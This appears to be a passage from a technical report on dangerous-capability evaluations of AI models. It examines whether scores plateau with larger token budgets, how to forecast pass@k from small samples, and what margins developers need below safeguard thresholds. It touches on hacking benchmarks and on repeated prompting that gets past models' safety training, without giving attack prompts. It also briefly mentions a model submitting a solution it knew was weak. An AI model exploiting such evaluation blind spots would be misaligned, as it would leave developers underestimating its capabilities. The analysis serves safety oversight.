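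A developer would need an answer to that question before downgrading a model. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. As of 23 November 2026, its announcement carried no notice that it had done so, and neither company appears to have reversed any of these classifications. Astra's status went from provisional to confirmed, and OpenAI was still treating new models as High in biology in February 2026.

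Downgrading is difficult because the developer has to produce the evidence it lacked at launch. By the time it has that evidence, it also has little to gain from downgrading. If the evidence took a year to collect, many users would have moved to a newer, more capable model, and clearing the old model would not show that the new one was safe.

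## Whether scores level off within affordable budgets

Evaluators need little safety margin for longer attempts if a model's score levels off at a budget they can afford. A developer that applied safeguards as a precaution could also use such a result as evidence for removing them.

Whether scores level off depends on the benchmark. Scores on some medical and software benchmarks barely change when budgets exceed those evaluators already use, while scores on hacking challenges were still climbing at 50 million tokens per attempt. Most of this evidence is about longer attempts, and there is much less on the effect of making more attempts.

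### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five without. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million per attempt. The team added existing AISI data on two cyber tests. Ten models attempted 71 separate hacking challenges with a cap of 50 million tokens, and five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a cap of 100 million.

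For the five main benchmarks, they compared scores at the cap with scores at the largest budget that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens per attempt) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
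| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets. This adjustment matters most for Terminal-Bench, which gained 1.3 points when its budget rose by only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, not far below the rate on FrontierMath, though a rate measured over such a short range is very uncertain. HealthBench gained 0.3 points from a budget 625 times as large, which is much stronger evidence that scores have levelled off than Terminal-Bench's small gain.

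Average growth over the whole range can hide a curve that rose early and then flattened. The slope at the cap is a better guide because it covers only the last doubling of the budget. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if that slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase. The slope was above 1 point for all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the hacking challenges. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so evaluators could have captured nearly all of those models' gains at an affordable budget. The SWE-Bench Pro results look partly like noise. Opus 4.5 was above 1 point only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it, and two late successes in 500 attempts are enough to put a model above 1 point.

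These differences greatly affect the margin. Suppose the evaluators tested at 10 million tokens per attempt and the target budget is 1 billion. If the average rates in the table continued, the evaluators would need a margin of about 18 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.2 points on HealthBench.

### Hacking tasks

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular found that scores on hacking tasks kept rising as budgets grew. According to AISI, larger budgets rarely changed results before November 2025, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Models released that month could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed.

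In this work, models solved roughly 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in a suite of 71. AISI said it had enough attempts to show that scores rose with budget, but too few to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used extra tokens.

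Even an individual attacker could afford the budgets at which these scores were still rising, since AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average. Evaluators therefore can't dismiss the unmeasured part of the curve as reachable only by a state. AISI later reported that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

Evaluators should consider how high a model's scores are when they level off, as well as whether they level off, as the results on The Last Ones show. Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, so its plateau is evidence that it lacks the capability. Mythos Preview's plateau is not, because the model had already completed most of the attack.

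### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens, using data from 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own hacking challenges. For each task, it recorded the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. That number rose roughly as a power of the time a person needs for the task, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

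A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One long task, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none of the models AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

A benchmark curve can also flatten because the benchmark lacks longer tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues with AISI co-authors, found that the number of tokens needed for success varies fairly little between attempts at the same task. Each task has its own narrow range of budgets in which a model goes from failing to succeeding, and averaging over many tasks with different ranges produces a smooth curve. If the longest task in a benchmark takes 5 million tokens, the curve will flatten soon after that, even if the model could also do work that takes 500 million. A plateau on hour-long tasks is therefore weak evidence about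 an attack that would take a person a week.

The time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to the token budget an agent needs for that task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with agents' token use on 500 software tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Of the tasks rated as taking less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because AISI counted only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, while these figures include tokens the agents wasted.

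Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model may use more compute. It may be doing larger tasks, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would cost. In METR's data, Redwood Research found that this relative cost was not rising from one model to the next at the task length each could complete half the time. Evaluators could therefore cap spending on each task at a share of the human cost. If the share were a tenth and an expert charged $100 an hour, an agent would get $10 for an hour-long task and $400 for a 40-hour week's work. A single cap for the whole benchmark would either waste money on the short tasks or cut off the long ones.

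### Software tasks that do level off

METR's results are the best evidence that extra tokens sometimes stop helping. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used until then. The gains beyond 5 million were modest, and METR judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to benefit from larger token budgets.

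METR (2026) found much the same with Claude Opus 4.5. Raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold barely changed METR's preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A poor scaffold probably doesn't explain this, because Claude Code did no better than METR's own much simpler scaffold, and OpenAI's Codex scaffold did not significantly improve GPT-5's results either.

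These findings fit with AISI's. In AISI's tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%, so METR's 5 million may be near the point where scores stop rising steeply. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, and a task of that length needs millions of tokens by AISI's rule, not hundreds of millions. But both METR results are for models from November 2025, so they are weak evidence about newer models.

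METR has not settled whether newer models' scores level off within affordable budgets. In a July note on capability metrics, METR (2026) drew agents' curves as flattening more than people's. It thought this was accurate for most tasks at the time but might change. One of its researchers, joelbkr, wrote in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the limits of token scaling were unclear to METR, though the approach seemed well suited to large software projects that divide into parts and to machine-learning experiments that reward trying many cheap options.

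Some agents' scores level off because the agents don't abandon their first plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents tasked with improving another model through further training. On its hardest benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million additional tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents had used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy. METR saw something similar in one run, where Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. A longer attempt doesn't help much in that situation, but a fresh attempt might begin with a better plan.

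### Plateaus caused by the test

The way a test handles long histories can make scores level off artificially, just as a cap on turns can. A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. Without a way to handle longer histories, a model with a 200,000-token window would have to stop or lose part of its work at about that point, and a larger token budget would make little difference. McFadyen and colleagues dealt with this by replacing earlier turns with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens.

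Their rule for ending repetitive attempts may have had a similar effect. It stopped an attempt when a separate model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent. Without feedback, only 8% of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts used their whole budget, compared with 34% on Terminal-Bench. A stopped attempt can't succeed later, so the rule guarantees that scores level off somewhat. Stopping most of these attempts was probably right, but a user who saw the model repeating itself could suggest a new approach and continue.

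Weak feedback can also make scores level off too early. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were correct, and 8.3 when they weren't. A plateau measured without feedback might therefore not hold for hacking, where attackers can usually see whether they have succeeded. It would be more realistic for laboratory work, where checking an answer may take weeks.

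McFadyen and colleagues say that the weak gains in their study apply only to their setup. Evaluators who find a plateau can check it by changing one restriction at a time, as METR did when it quadrupled Opus 4.5's budget and compared two scaffolds. If the score stays flat after several changes, evaluators have a much better reason to use a small margin.

### Why newer models may need a larger margin

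On some benchmarks, newer models gain more from each increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model's score rose after the model began to solve tasks, then ranked the models by that rate and by release date. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.94 on the hacking challenges, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks. The results outside hacking come from only six models.

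The newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while those of the later models generally kept improving. In AISI's hacking tests, one recent model's time horizon rose about sixfold when its budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

A margin measured on last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's. In a hypothetical example, an old model gains 4 points from a larger budget, so the developer sets the alert level 5 points below the threshold. The new model scores 10 points below the threshold in the usual test and would gain 15 with the larger budget. The developer would release it without the stronger safeguards, although it is capable enough to need them.

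Improvement is uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The margin in points also shrinks again once a model approaches full marks, because it has little left to gain. At that stage, evaluators need harder tasks more than a larger budget.

### Splitting a fixed budget

When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed token total across ten attempts, the gain varied widely between benchmarks. The table gives the share of tasks that models solved at least once at each benchmark's cap, and the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

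| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts sharing the same tokens | Total budget at which ten do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

HealthBench scores barely rose with longer attempts, but they rose 28 points when the same tokens were split into ten attempts. Extra budget was therefore useful even though the curve for attempt length was flat.

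Part of that gain may come from grading errors. HealthBench has no simple right answers, so the researchers counted a response as a success if its score was above the median. Of the responses they checked, their AI grader scored about 17% too high by more than 0.2, on a scale where full marks are 1, and about as many too low. When a measure counts the best of ten attempts, one generous error can turn ten failures into a success, so the researchers' argument that such errors cancel out is weak here. The 19-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more trustworthy because the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers on that test.

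On the other three benchmarks, ten attempts did better only near the cap, as expected from Jorgensen and colleagues' result. If a task takes about 10 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million tokens each will nearly always fail.

*When Agents Slow Down* gives a rule for when an agent should start again. Suppose one user makes n independent attempts, another makes m, and each keeps her best solution. Every attempt has the same chance of being the best overall, so the odds that the first user wins are n to m, which is an advantage of 400 × log10(n/m) Elo points. Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth 400 points on any task, and an agent should keep extending its current attempt only while its score rises by more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget.

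In the paper, four agents attempted 14 open-ended tasks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. All four were still improving at the end, but more slowly. On a shape-packing puzzle, three attempts sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long attempt by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. A 264-point lead means the best of the three would beat the long attempt's solution about 82% of the time. An evaluator who tests only one long attempt, or only many short ones, could therefore miss the most effective way to use the budget.

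None of this shows what would happen with hundreds or thousands of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues ran at most ten attempts per model on each task, and they split a fixed token total among them, so each of the ten attempts at FrontierMath had only 1 million tokens. An attacker with more money could make ten or even a thousand attempts of 10 million tokens each. Additional full-length attempts might still help newer models substantially, even though these models gained less from splitting a fixed total.

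The hacking data have the same gap, with only five attempts per task. If a model fails all five, its true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 45%, at 95% confidence.

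## Whether small samples can predict results at larger budgets

An evaluator who can't run a thousand attempts at each task may try to predict the result from ten or a hundred. If the model has never solved a particular task, a small sample provides almost no information about how it would do in a thousand attempts. Forecasts of the average over many tasks have been much more accurate, often within a few percentage points of the actual result. But they depend on an assumption about the hardest tasks that evaluators can't confirm from a small sample.

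### One task and no successes

Suppose a model fails all n attempts at a task, and the evaluator assumes only that the attempts are independent and share the same success rate p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, she can rule out every p that would make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves an upper limit on pass@k of

pass@k ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

The limit depends only on the ratio of k to n. If she has run the whole target budget, k equals n and the limit is 95%. To lower it to 5%, she needs about 58 failures for every attempt in the target budget, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is 58.4.

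| Failures in a row | Upper limit on pass@1000 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Practically 100% |
| 100 | Practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 4,300 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 26% |
| 58,400 | 5% |

At HAL's average price per attempt, 58,400 attempts cost about $105,000 for one task. Lowering the confidence level to 80% doesn't help much, because the evaluator would still need 31 failures for every attempt in the target budget. Testing alone therefore can't establish the safety margin for a single task, since any affordable run of failures leaves the upper limit on the chance of success within the target budget close to 100%.

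A better extrapolation formula would not help, because a small sample contains too little information. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when the true probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the observed rate is almost always zero, whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Splitting the task into steps

When a task consists of several steps that the model must complete in order, evaluators can learn more from a few failures by setting up the start of each step and letting the model try that step alone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026, preprint) works out how much a record of failures at every step implies about the whole task.

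In one example, a task has four steps and the model fails ten tries at each. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, these results show, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task within 169 tries at individual steps is at most 1%. Forty failures at the whole task would leave open a success rate of nearly 9% per attempt at the same confidence. The step-by-step result is much stronger because completing the task requires four unlikely successes in a row.

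If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the same record covers only 10 tries instead of 169. A hacker who has stolen a password, for example, can usually keep using it while retrying the next step. Evaluators therefore need to know what an attacker loses after a failure before they can use this method.

They also have to assume that the model is no better at a step after reaching it by itself than when it starts from the prepared situation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this assumption. A model that has broken into a network by itself may have learned things that the evaluators left out of the prepared situation.

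### Why averages follow a power law

Most evaluations report the share of a set of tasks that a model solves. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how this share grows with more attempts, running open models up to 10,000 times per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of school math competition problems.

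Many of the curves were regular enough to fit a power law of the form

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides the left-hand side by the same number. If an imaginary model solves 10% of tasks with one attempt and 32% with ten, the left-hand side has halved, and halving it twice more gives 56% with a hundred attempts and 75% with a thousand. An evaluator could measure the start of such a curve and extend it.

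Some curves didn't fit, most noticeably the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal mathematical proofs. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, so there was no curve to extend.

The regularity is surprising because the failure rate on a single task falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the failure rate after k attempts is (1 − p)^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on individual problems and traced the slower decline in the average to the spread of difficulty. The model soon solves the easy tasks, and the average then depends on the few it hardly ever solves. A task with a 50% success rate has about a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts. If the success rates of many tasks are spread evenly between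 0% and 100%, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), so it takes about a thousand attempts to reach 0.1%.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the number of very hard tasks itself follows one as success rates approach zero. This explains an exception in earlier measurements of how often repeated prompting got past models' safety training. The success rate against one version of Llama 3 rose faster than any power law because none of the prompts was very hard.

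An evaluator who runs ten attempts per task will see no successes on most of the tasks that determine the result at a thousand attempts. She can't tell which of these the model solves once in 500 attempts and which it will never solve, so to forecast the result she has to assume how many are of each kind.

### Fitting the spread of difficulty

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticised predicting pass rates by extending a line fitted to the early part of the curve. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. The curve may also follow a power law only at values of k larger than the evaluator reached. In the paper's tests, the extended lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

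They modelled the tasks instead of the curve. Their method assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of shapes between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It finds the parameters that best explain how many successes each task had, an approach called a beta-binomial fit. The forecast is then

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard function in calculus. At large k, the share of unsolved tasks shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α). Suppose α is 0.3 and the model solved 60% of tasks within a hundred attempts. Ten times as many attempts would halve the unsolved share from 40% to 20%, so the forecast for a thousand attempts is 80%.

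Kazdan and colleagues also changed how they allocate attempts, giving each new one to the task with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. The result at a thousand attempts depends heavily on whether a hard task has a success rate of 0.2% or zero, and only more attempts at that task can distinguish the two. That result is the same whether the model solves an easy task 25% or 75% of the time.

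To test the method, they used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and getting past models' safety training. They gave each forecasting method a small part of the record, typically between one and a hundred attempts per problem on average, and compared its predictions for up to a thousand attempts with the full record. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods' error.

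The paper shows most of its errors on real data as shaded charts, and its exact figures come from a simulation with 64 tasks and only 256 attempts in total. The beta-binomial forecast of pass@1000 had a typical error of 0.4 percentage points when every task got the same number of attempts, and 0.2 points when the hard tasks got more. A forecast adapted from Schaeffer and colleagues' method had typical errors of 17 and 5 points in the same two cases. However, the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the simulation matched the beta-binomial method's assumption exactly.

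Errors were larger in a separate test on real data. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a beta-binomial fit to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts from 100. The predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average across 12 settings and by 6 points in the worst one. Nine of the 12 were too low.

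### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoided the problem of samples that contain no harmful answers by measuring small probabilities directly. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Researchers with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer to a prompt, even if that answer would appear only once in a million responses.

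They did this for a few hundred prompts at a time and kept the ten with the highest probabilities. They then converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that scored at least as high. Extending the line gives the highest probability they should expect among, for example, 90,000 prompts. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

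In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of those about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were that close. The average error in those settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Because the true probabilities were mostly tiny, the average absolute error was still less than two percentage points.

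Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake in a safety decision, so their method tended to err on the side of caution, while the beta-binomial forecasts in Feng and colleagues' test tended to be too low.

These results concern larger numbers of prompts rather than repeated attempts at one task. They are most relevant to a developer who wants to know whether any of a million users will happen on wording that works. Evaluators could use the same technique for capability tests in which success means producing one short, known answer, but not easily for a hacking task, where a model can succeed through countless sequences of actions over millions of tokens. When Jones and colleagues counted successes in sampled answers instead of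 reading off probabilities, the compute required limited them to a smaller experiment, but the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* covers increases of at most a thousandfold in the number of prompts, and the later prompts always came from the same source as the earlier ones. An attacker who adapts her prompts would break that condition.

### What a fixed number of attempts leaves open

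All the forecasts from success counts depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of difficulty across tasks. In a September 2026 preprint, Singh and Singh found that without such an assumption, a fixed number of attempts per task generally doesn't determine pass@k for any k larger than that number, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

Suppose a model has no chance on half the tasks in benchmark A and succeeds on 20% of attempts at the other half. On benchmark B, it succeeds on 5% of attempts at four-fifths of the tasks and 30% of attempts at the rest. An evaluator runs two attempts at every task.

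| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no success in two attempts | 82% | 82% |
| Tasks with one success | 16% | 16% |
| Tasks with two successes | 2% | 2% |
| pass@10 | 45% | 52% |
| pass@100 | 50% | 99.5% |

With two attempts per task, the two benchmarks give the same results, and they would even with a million tasks. Yet with a hundred attempts per task, the model solves half the tasks in A and nearly all of those in B. A third attempt per task would begin to distinguish the benchmarks, since the model would succeed on all three attempts for 0.4% of the tasks in A and 0.55% of those in B.

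Two attempts per task reveal the average of p and the average of p², which are the same for A and B. In general, n attempts reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. Pass@k depends on the averages up to p^k, so when k is larger than n, some of those averages are missing, and testing more tasks doesn't supply them. There are exceptions. For instance, if the model never succeeds at half the tasks and always succeeds at the rest, only one spread of difficulty fits the results, so pass@k can still be predicted.

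The mathematics behind the recent preprint is well established. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) proved the same limit for repeated trials on many individuals. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes the usual workaround, which is to assume that success rates follow a beta distribution or take only a few distinct values. So the beta-binomial forecast fills in the missing averages with an assumption that may be good but that the data can't confirm.

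### How wide the range is in practice

An identified interval is the range of large-budget results that fit everything evaluators can learn from a small-budget test, without further assumptions. Singh and Singh calculated such intervals from the records of 10,000 attempts per task that Brown and colleagues had published. They worked out what evaluators would see from only 16 attempts per task on an unlimited number of tasks with the same mix of difficulty, then found the lowest and highest pass@1000 that would fit those results.

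| Benchmark and model | pass@16 | Identified interval for pass@1000 | pass@1000 from the full record | Highest failure rate divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 15.8% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% | 1.5 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 66.9% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.3% | 183 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 80.7% | 92.5% to almost 100% | 96.9% | 2,612 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic), Llama-3-70B | 99.2% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% | 2.2 |

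On CodeContests, the model solved 15.8% of the tasks within 16 attempts. From those data alone, an evaluator could tell only that it would solve between 22.5% and 49.7% within 1,000 attempts. The full record gives 28.7%, near the bottom of that range.

The preprint emphasises the ratios in the last column, which can mislead. For a threshold that specifies a pass rate, the relevant measure is the interval's width in percentage points. On MATH, the highest failure rate compatible with the larger model's results is 2,612 times the lowest, but this is the difference between solving 92.5% of the tasks and solving nearly all of them. On CodeContests, the ratio is only 1.5, but the interval is 27 points wide, the widest of the four.

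With 64 attempts per task instead of 16, the CodeContests interval narrows to almost exactly 28.7%, and the intervals for the two MATH results narrow to about 0.2 and 0.1 points. This is encouraging because 64 attempts take only about a fifteenth as much compute as a thousand.

Evaluators shouldn't expect the same precision from 64 attempts in their own tests. The calculation assumes unlimited tasks, but this dataset has only 140 from CodeContests. Singh and Singh also provide a cruder method that is valid for a limited number of tasks and uses only the share of tasks with no successes. In simulated tests with 16 attempts at each CodeContests task, it typically placed pass@1000 between 10% and nearly 100%. They describe, but don't carry out, a better method that would use the success counts for all tasks and give a narrower range.

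The 28.7% pass@1000 figure depends on how evaluators treat tasks the model never solved. The model failed 87 of the 140 CodeContests tasks in all 10,000 attempts, and the figure is calculated as if its chance of solving them were exactly zero. A common statistical adjustment, which adds half a success to each task's record, raises pass@1000 to about 32%.

Evaluators also seem to have no simple way to tell whether an interval will be narrow. In a simulation with 128 tasks, Singh and Singh changed only the easy tasks, where the model succeeded at least 20% of the time. The relative width of the interval for the failure rate at 16 attempts per task changed by a factor of 28. Evaluators therefore have to calculate the interval for their own data.

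### Where the beta-binomial forecast missed

Singh and Singh also fitted the beta-binomial model to the results they expected at 64 attempts per task and compared its forecasts with the full record. Throughout, they used the adjustment for tasks that looked impossible.

| Benchmark and model | Forecast of pass@1000 | Value from the adjusted full record | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 27.7% | 31.9% | 4.2 too low |
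| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 93.4% | 2.2 too low |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 95.7% | 97.0% | 1.3 too low |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 0.2 too high |

These are modest errors for a forecast that covers 16 times as many attempts as the data. The GSM8K forecast was by far the worst when measured by the ratio of failure rates, since it predicted about one unsolved task in 100,000 and the record implied about one in 500. It was still the least harmful of the four for a safety decision, because the pass rates differed by only about 0.2 percentage points and the forecast overstated what the model could do.

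The other three forecasts understated the model's ability, as did most forecasts in Feng and colleagues' test. This is a reason to put most of the allowance for error above the forecast, although two sets of results on older models don't establish a general bias.

The errors come from the assumed shape of the distribution, so adding more tasks would not remove them. The four GSM8K figures are an example. One task in that dataset had a success rate of 0.13%, and all the others were above 20%. A smooth beta distribution can't easily represent one very hard task among many easy ones, so the forecast barely accounted for it. A set of dangerous-capability tasks could well have the same structure, with many routine exercises and one or two that resemble a real attack.

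### Checking forecasts against larger budgets

Supporters of forecasting can reply that people use many models whose assumptions they can't prove, and judge them by whether their predictions come true. An evaluator can test a forecast this way by holding back part of her data. For example, she can forecast pass@200 from the first 20 attempts at each task, then compare the forecast with the result from all 200. Singh and Singh accept that a forecast can be useful if it passes such tests, but they object to treating it as something the small sample has established.

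I think the reply is right, but a successful check at one budget gives limited assurance about a much larger one. Suppose a tenth of the tasks have a 0.05% chance of success per attempt, and the forecast wrongly treats them as impossible. The mistake lowers the predicted pass@200 by less than one percentage point, which ordinary noise would hide. The error grows to about 4 points at 1,000 attempts and nearly 10 at 10,000.

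A better check is to run an earlier or smaller model at the full target budget and see how well the forecasting method predicts its results. Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family had similarly shaped curves on the same benchmark, with better models reaching the same results in fewer attempts. If that still holds, running a smaller model at full budget could show what curve shape to expect from larger models in its family. Evaluators would have to confirm this on current models, because the families in that study date from 2024 or earlier.

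### Old models and independent attempts

Schaeffer and colleagues, Kazdan and colleagues, and Singh and Singh all used the model attempts that Brown and colleagues published in 2024, so their findings do not independently confirm one another. The models that made those attempts are far weaker than current ones. The attempts were mostly short answers to public mathematics and programming problems, which the models may have seen in training. None of these studies tested forecasts on long hacking tasks, where a thousand attempts at one task can cost thousands of dollars.

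The records also limit what researchers can test, because 10,000 attempts per task are too few to measure success rates much below one in 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

Both the forecasts and the identified intervals assume independent attempts with a fixed success rate. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use each attempt to improve the next, and Singh and Singh exclude correlated attempts. If an attacker improves her prompt after each failure, her results could exceed even the top of an identified interval.

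Attempts can also depend on each other because they share a cause. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of choosing the right approach. If she chooses correctly, everything she tries works, and otherwise nothing does. If she sticks with her choice, a thousand attempts at a task have the same 10% chance of success as one, although the formula for independent attempts gives practically 100%. The same dependence can also make the risk higher than the formula gives. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a two-step task, where she has a 10% chance of completing both steps in two tries, compared with 1% if the tries were independent.

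### Choosing the size of the margin

In the full records, going from 16 attempts to 1,000 raised the pass rate by 13 points on CodeContests, by less than 1 point on GSM8K, and on MATH by 26 points for the smaller model and 16 points for the larger one. The 15-point fixed margin from the earlier example would have been enough for CodeContests and GSM8K, but too small for both models on MATH.

An evaluator can use the top of the identified interval in place of a fixed margin. On CodeContests, this means adding 34 points to the measured 15.8%, although 13 would have been enough. The margin is this large because it avoids assumptions, but whether the excess matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is a pass@1000 of 60%, the whole interval lies below it, so 16 attempts per task are enough to show that the model is under the threshold. If the threshold is 20%, the whole interval lies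 above it, and the developer needs the stronger safeguards even though the measured score was below 20%. The result is uncertain only if the threshold is between 22.5% and 49.7%. With a limited number of tasks, the interval would be wider and more thresholds would fall inside it.

When the threshold falls inside the interval, extra attempts per task are the best use of money. At HAL's average price, 64 attempts at each of the 140 CodeContests tasks would cost about $16,000, compared with $250,000 for a thousand at each. The evaluator can save more by moving attempts from tasks the model has already solved several times to those it hasn't solved at all. She must then analyse the data with a method that allows for unequal numbers of attempts, such as the beta-binomial fit.

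If an evaluator has no budget left, a forecast is better than the raw score, provided she adds an allowance for past forecast errors. Published forecasts have missed by up to 6 points, which suggests an allowance of at least that size when the target budget is 10 to 16 times the tested one and the tasks resemble those in the studies. For hacking or laboratory tasks, or for a hundredfold increase from ten attempts to a thousand, nobody has published comparable forecast errors on which to base an allowance.

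An average over many tasks is also the wrong measure if success at one particular task would be enough to cause a disaster. After ten failures at that task, the upper limit on pass@1000 is still practically 100%, however well the evaluator can forecast the rest of the benchmark. She can test the task's steps separately if she knows that failures erase an attacker's progress. Otherwise, the developer has to decide from other evidence, such as the model's results on easier versions of the task, or apply the safeguards without knowing whether they are necessary.

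## Whether one success in many attempts counts as a capability

A margin for untested attempts is useful only if a rare success is dangerous. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 1% of its attempts. A user who can recognize a right answer can keep asking until she gets one, and she has a 63% chance of getting one within a hundred attempts. A user who can't recognize it may also have a right answer among her hundred, but if she picks one at random, the chance that it's right is still 1%.

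For the first user, evaluators need to know pass@k, where k is the number of attempts she can make, even if that is more than they could run. For the second, they need to know how the model typically performs, and ten attempts are enough to show whether its success rate is closer to 1% or 80%.

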